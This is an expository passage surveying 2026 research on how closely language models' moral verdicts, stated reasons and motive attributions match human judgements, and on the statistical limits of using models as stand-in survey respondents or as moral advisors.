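Even on new cases, a language model can match people's verdicts for reasons that they would not give. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part. Three of five annotators judged each item, and the majority verdict became the target. All five had a broadly Central European background. They are too few to represent even Central Europeans, so the scores mainly measure how closely the models match these five people.

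The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 88.9% of the majority verdicts. Two annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but the two figures are not comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If any two of three judges agree 88.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three agree about 82% of the time, and each matches the majority about 94% of the time. (Part of that is because the judge's own vote counts towards the majority.)

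For three parts of the benchmark, annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. The table shows how much those reasons overlapped. In the first two rows, judges could choose several principles, and the score is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the score is 1/3. The last two rows give the share of items on which two judges chose the same reason. "Leading models" are the three commercial ones.

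| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Two leading models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Status of an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Grounds in justice cases | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The overlap of 0.35 is not far below the 0.42 between two annotators, so most of the mismatch would also occur between two people. The last column includes four weaker models, so the leading ones may do somewhat better.

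The better evidence is that models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one item, a man says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two annotators called it irrelevant and every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant" (38%), whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than the annotators.

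Such differences could matter in new cases. If the driver had said instead that he borrowed the car from his sister, someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant would reject this one too, but someone who objected only to the theft might accept it. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so a researcher should test the model on the second case rather than rely on the reasons it gave for the first.

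### Motives that people see and models do not

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found a similar gap in judgements of character. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the doctor's character and four possible motives on scales from 1 to 6.

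Wu and Dreher compared five language models with two existing sets of human answers, using the average rating under each of the doctor's four choices as the target. One set came from 125 people recruited through a university mailing list and a popular psychology magazine's website, 78% of them women. The other came from 742 members of an online panel, who were on average about 16 years older. The models' instructions described the German population, but neither group was a random sample of it.

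For the first sample, the models' average character ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 or more. This is weak evidence, because each correlation is calculated from only four points. Two unrelated sets of four numbers will correlate at 0.90 or more about one time in 20. One model had a correlation of 0.92 even though it gave the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same rating.

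The motive ratings differed more clearly. When the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people in the first sample rated him no more concerned for others (a change of −0.01 points), but every model rated him more concerned, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The same people also rated him 0.66 points more hostile towards his colleague, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. Recalibrating the scale would not remove this difference, because the two sets of ratings point to different motives for reporting the fraud.

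A follow-up by Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same charitable pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. They also compared answers from one model, Gemma 4 12B, with answers that 201 people had written in their own words about an employee who discovers misconduct at an insurance company. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of the human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, but at most 1% of the model's answers did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish.

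The model's ratings might have understated its suspicion of malice because its developers had trained it to be polite. To test this, Wu and Shi trained simple statistical detectors to recognise each motive from the numbers inside the model, then compared the detectors' readings with the model's ratings. For hostility and self-interest, the ratings and readings did not clearly differ, so the test showed no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the readings. The test covered only one fairly small model, and its results depend on the detectors identifying the motives correctly.

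Both papers use closely related stories about whistleblowers, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis. The results also don't show that the models judge worse than people. The stories leave the whistleblower's motive open, and a philosopher might think it fairer not to suspect malice without evidence. But a psychologist who used these models to study how people judge whistleblowers would miss people's suspicion of malice.

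### How verdicts change with the details

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether changing the details of a case affects models' verdicts the way it affects people's. In one of their scenarios, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

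The study tested 22 models and surveyed 132 unpaid volunteers, 86% of whom had a European cultural background and 71% of whom were under 35. Each volunteer saw one version of each of 20 scenarios. The target for the models was the share of volunteers who chose to break the rule. The volunteers were told to go with their gut feeling, so Rawls would not have counted their answers as considered judgements.

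All three variations made people more willing to break the rule, by 12 percentage points for family, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for better consequences. Most of the models responded most strongly to better consequences. A model that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, the most of any model Sauter and Schirmer compared in detail. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its responses to consequences and to suffering correlated more closely with people's across scenarios, at 0.52 and 0.61 compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini.

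The survey is too small to support that last comparison. With 132 people divided among four versions, about 33 judged each one, so the standard error of the shift in a single scenario is around 10 to 12 percentage points, about as large as the average shift. This much noise puts a low ceiling on the correlation any model could reach with the measured shifts. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation of 0.52 also has a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.78, and GPT-4o Mini's 0.40 is well within it. The small sample also leaves it uncertain whether people respond more to family than to consequences. A model that matches the average verdict still may not match what changes it, but ranking the models would take a much larger survey.

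### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers want to use language models as a cheap source of judgements to test theories against, rather than as theories to be tested. Danica Dillion and colleagues encouraged this idea in 2023, when they reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios.

A correlation that high helps predict which of two acts people will think worse, but it is weak evidence of the level of their ratings or how much they disagree. Wu and Dreher summarise later work that found problems with both. In a 2025 study, Grizzard and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between human and model averages, but the model's ratings differed from the human average on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. In 2026, Xie and colleagues compared 15 models with seven large social surveys and found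 that the models' answers varied too little.

In the Canadian example, 80% of people permitted diverting the trolley. Suppose the researcher instead puts the question to a language model 1,000 times, and 990 of the outputs are "permissible". She would report 99% approval, with a 95% interval from about 98.4% to 99.6%. The majority verdict is correct, but her estimate of disagreement is 1% instead of 20%. Wu and Dreher point out that such answers are repeated samples from one system, not responses from independent people, so asking another 9,000 times would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

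Researchers often try to restore the missing variety by telling the model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old woman. Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that this can misrepresent the group or flatten the differences within it. In Wu and Dreher's study, such instructions had little effect. Making the imaginary respondents 15.7 years older, to match the age gap between the two human samples, changed the models' average ratings by at most 0.22 points. The human samples differed by 0.34 points in how much duty they attributed to the doctor, but no model showed a difference larger than 0.07. Age may not explain the human difference, because the samples also differed in how people were recruited and how the story was told.

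In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 12 well-known experiments in psychology and economics, few of them about morality. Agreement between the models' results and the human results was limited and inconsistent. The models' answers tended to cluster at two extremes, while people's clustered around one middle value. Using larger models or combining models did not reliably improve agreement.

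A model can still save effort if researchers check its predictions against real people's judgements. Suppose a model predicts an average approval of 60% across 1,000 cases, and a researcher then surveys people about 100 of those cases chosen at random. If people's approval averages 8 points lower than the model predicted for those 100 cases, her corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 52%. This estimate can be more precise than one from the survey alone if the model's errors vary less across cases than people's approval does.

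Researchers also can't independently test a model against its own verdicts, because the score would measure only how consistently the model repeats itself. Using a different company's model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two have probably learned from much of the same text. In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of the leading models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, but none matched the human majority more than 88.9% of the time. Replacing the annotators with one of these models would therefore have tended to raise the others' scores without making their verdicts any more like people's.

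On difficult cases, the choice of model would matter a great deal. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested five leading models on 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79, but agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. This is partly because those 21 include only scenarios on which at least one model dissented. But they include versions of the footbridge case and of torturing a prisoner to find a bomb, which are the kind of cases that separate ethical theories.

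### Comparing a model's advice with an ethicist's

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that a representative sample of 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on most qualities, without knowing the source. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

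These ratings measure *perceived* expertise. Raters can't tell whether advice is correct unless they know the right answer, and people write to advice columns because the answer isn't obvious. Raters may call advice correct because they already agreed with it, or because it is clear and well organised. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that a model's language and structure may affect how intelligent it seems to people. A newspaper columnist also writes to interest readers, which a chatbot doesn't need to do, so the comparison mixes differences in style with differences in judgement.

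Such ratings are hard to interpret. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment included answers from professional philosophers, and raters did not significantly prefer these to answers from the public on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at the tasks, or they may be better in ways that untrained raters don't notice. If the second explanation is right, raters could also prefer a model's answers even if the model didn't reason well.

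A fairer test would rewrite all the advice in the same style and at the same length, and ask ethicists who hold rival theories to rate it without knowing who wrote it. Their ratings would still be moral judgements, but would depend less on polish or on one theory. The researcher could also add mistakes that anyone can verify, such as advice to tell a secret to someone who, according to the letter, already knows it. If the ratings don't fall, the raters are not checking the advice closely enough for their ratings to be evidence of its quality.
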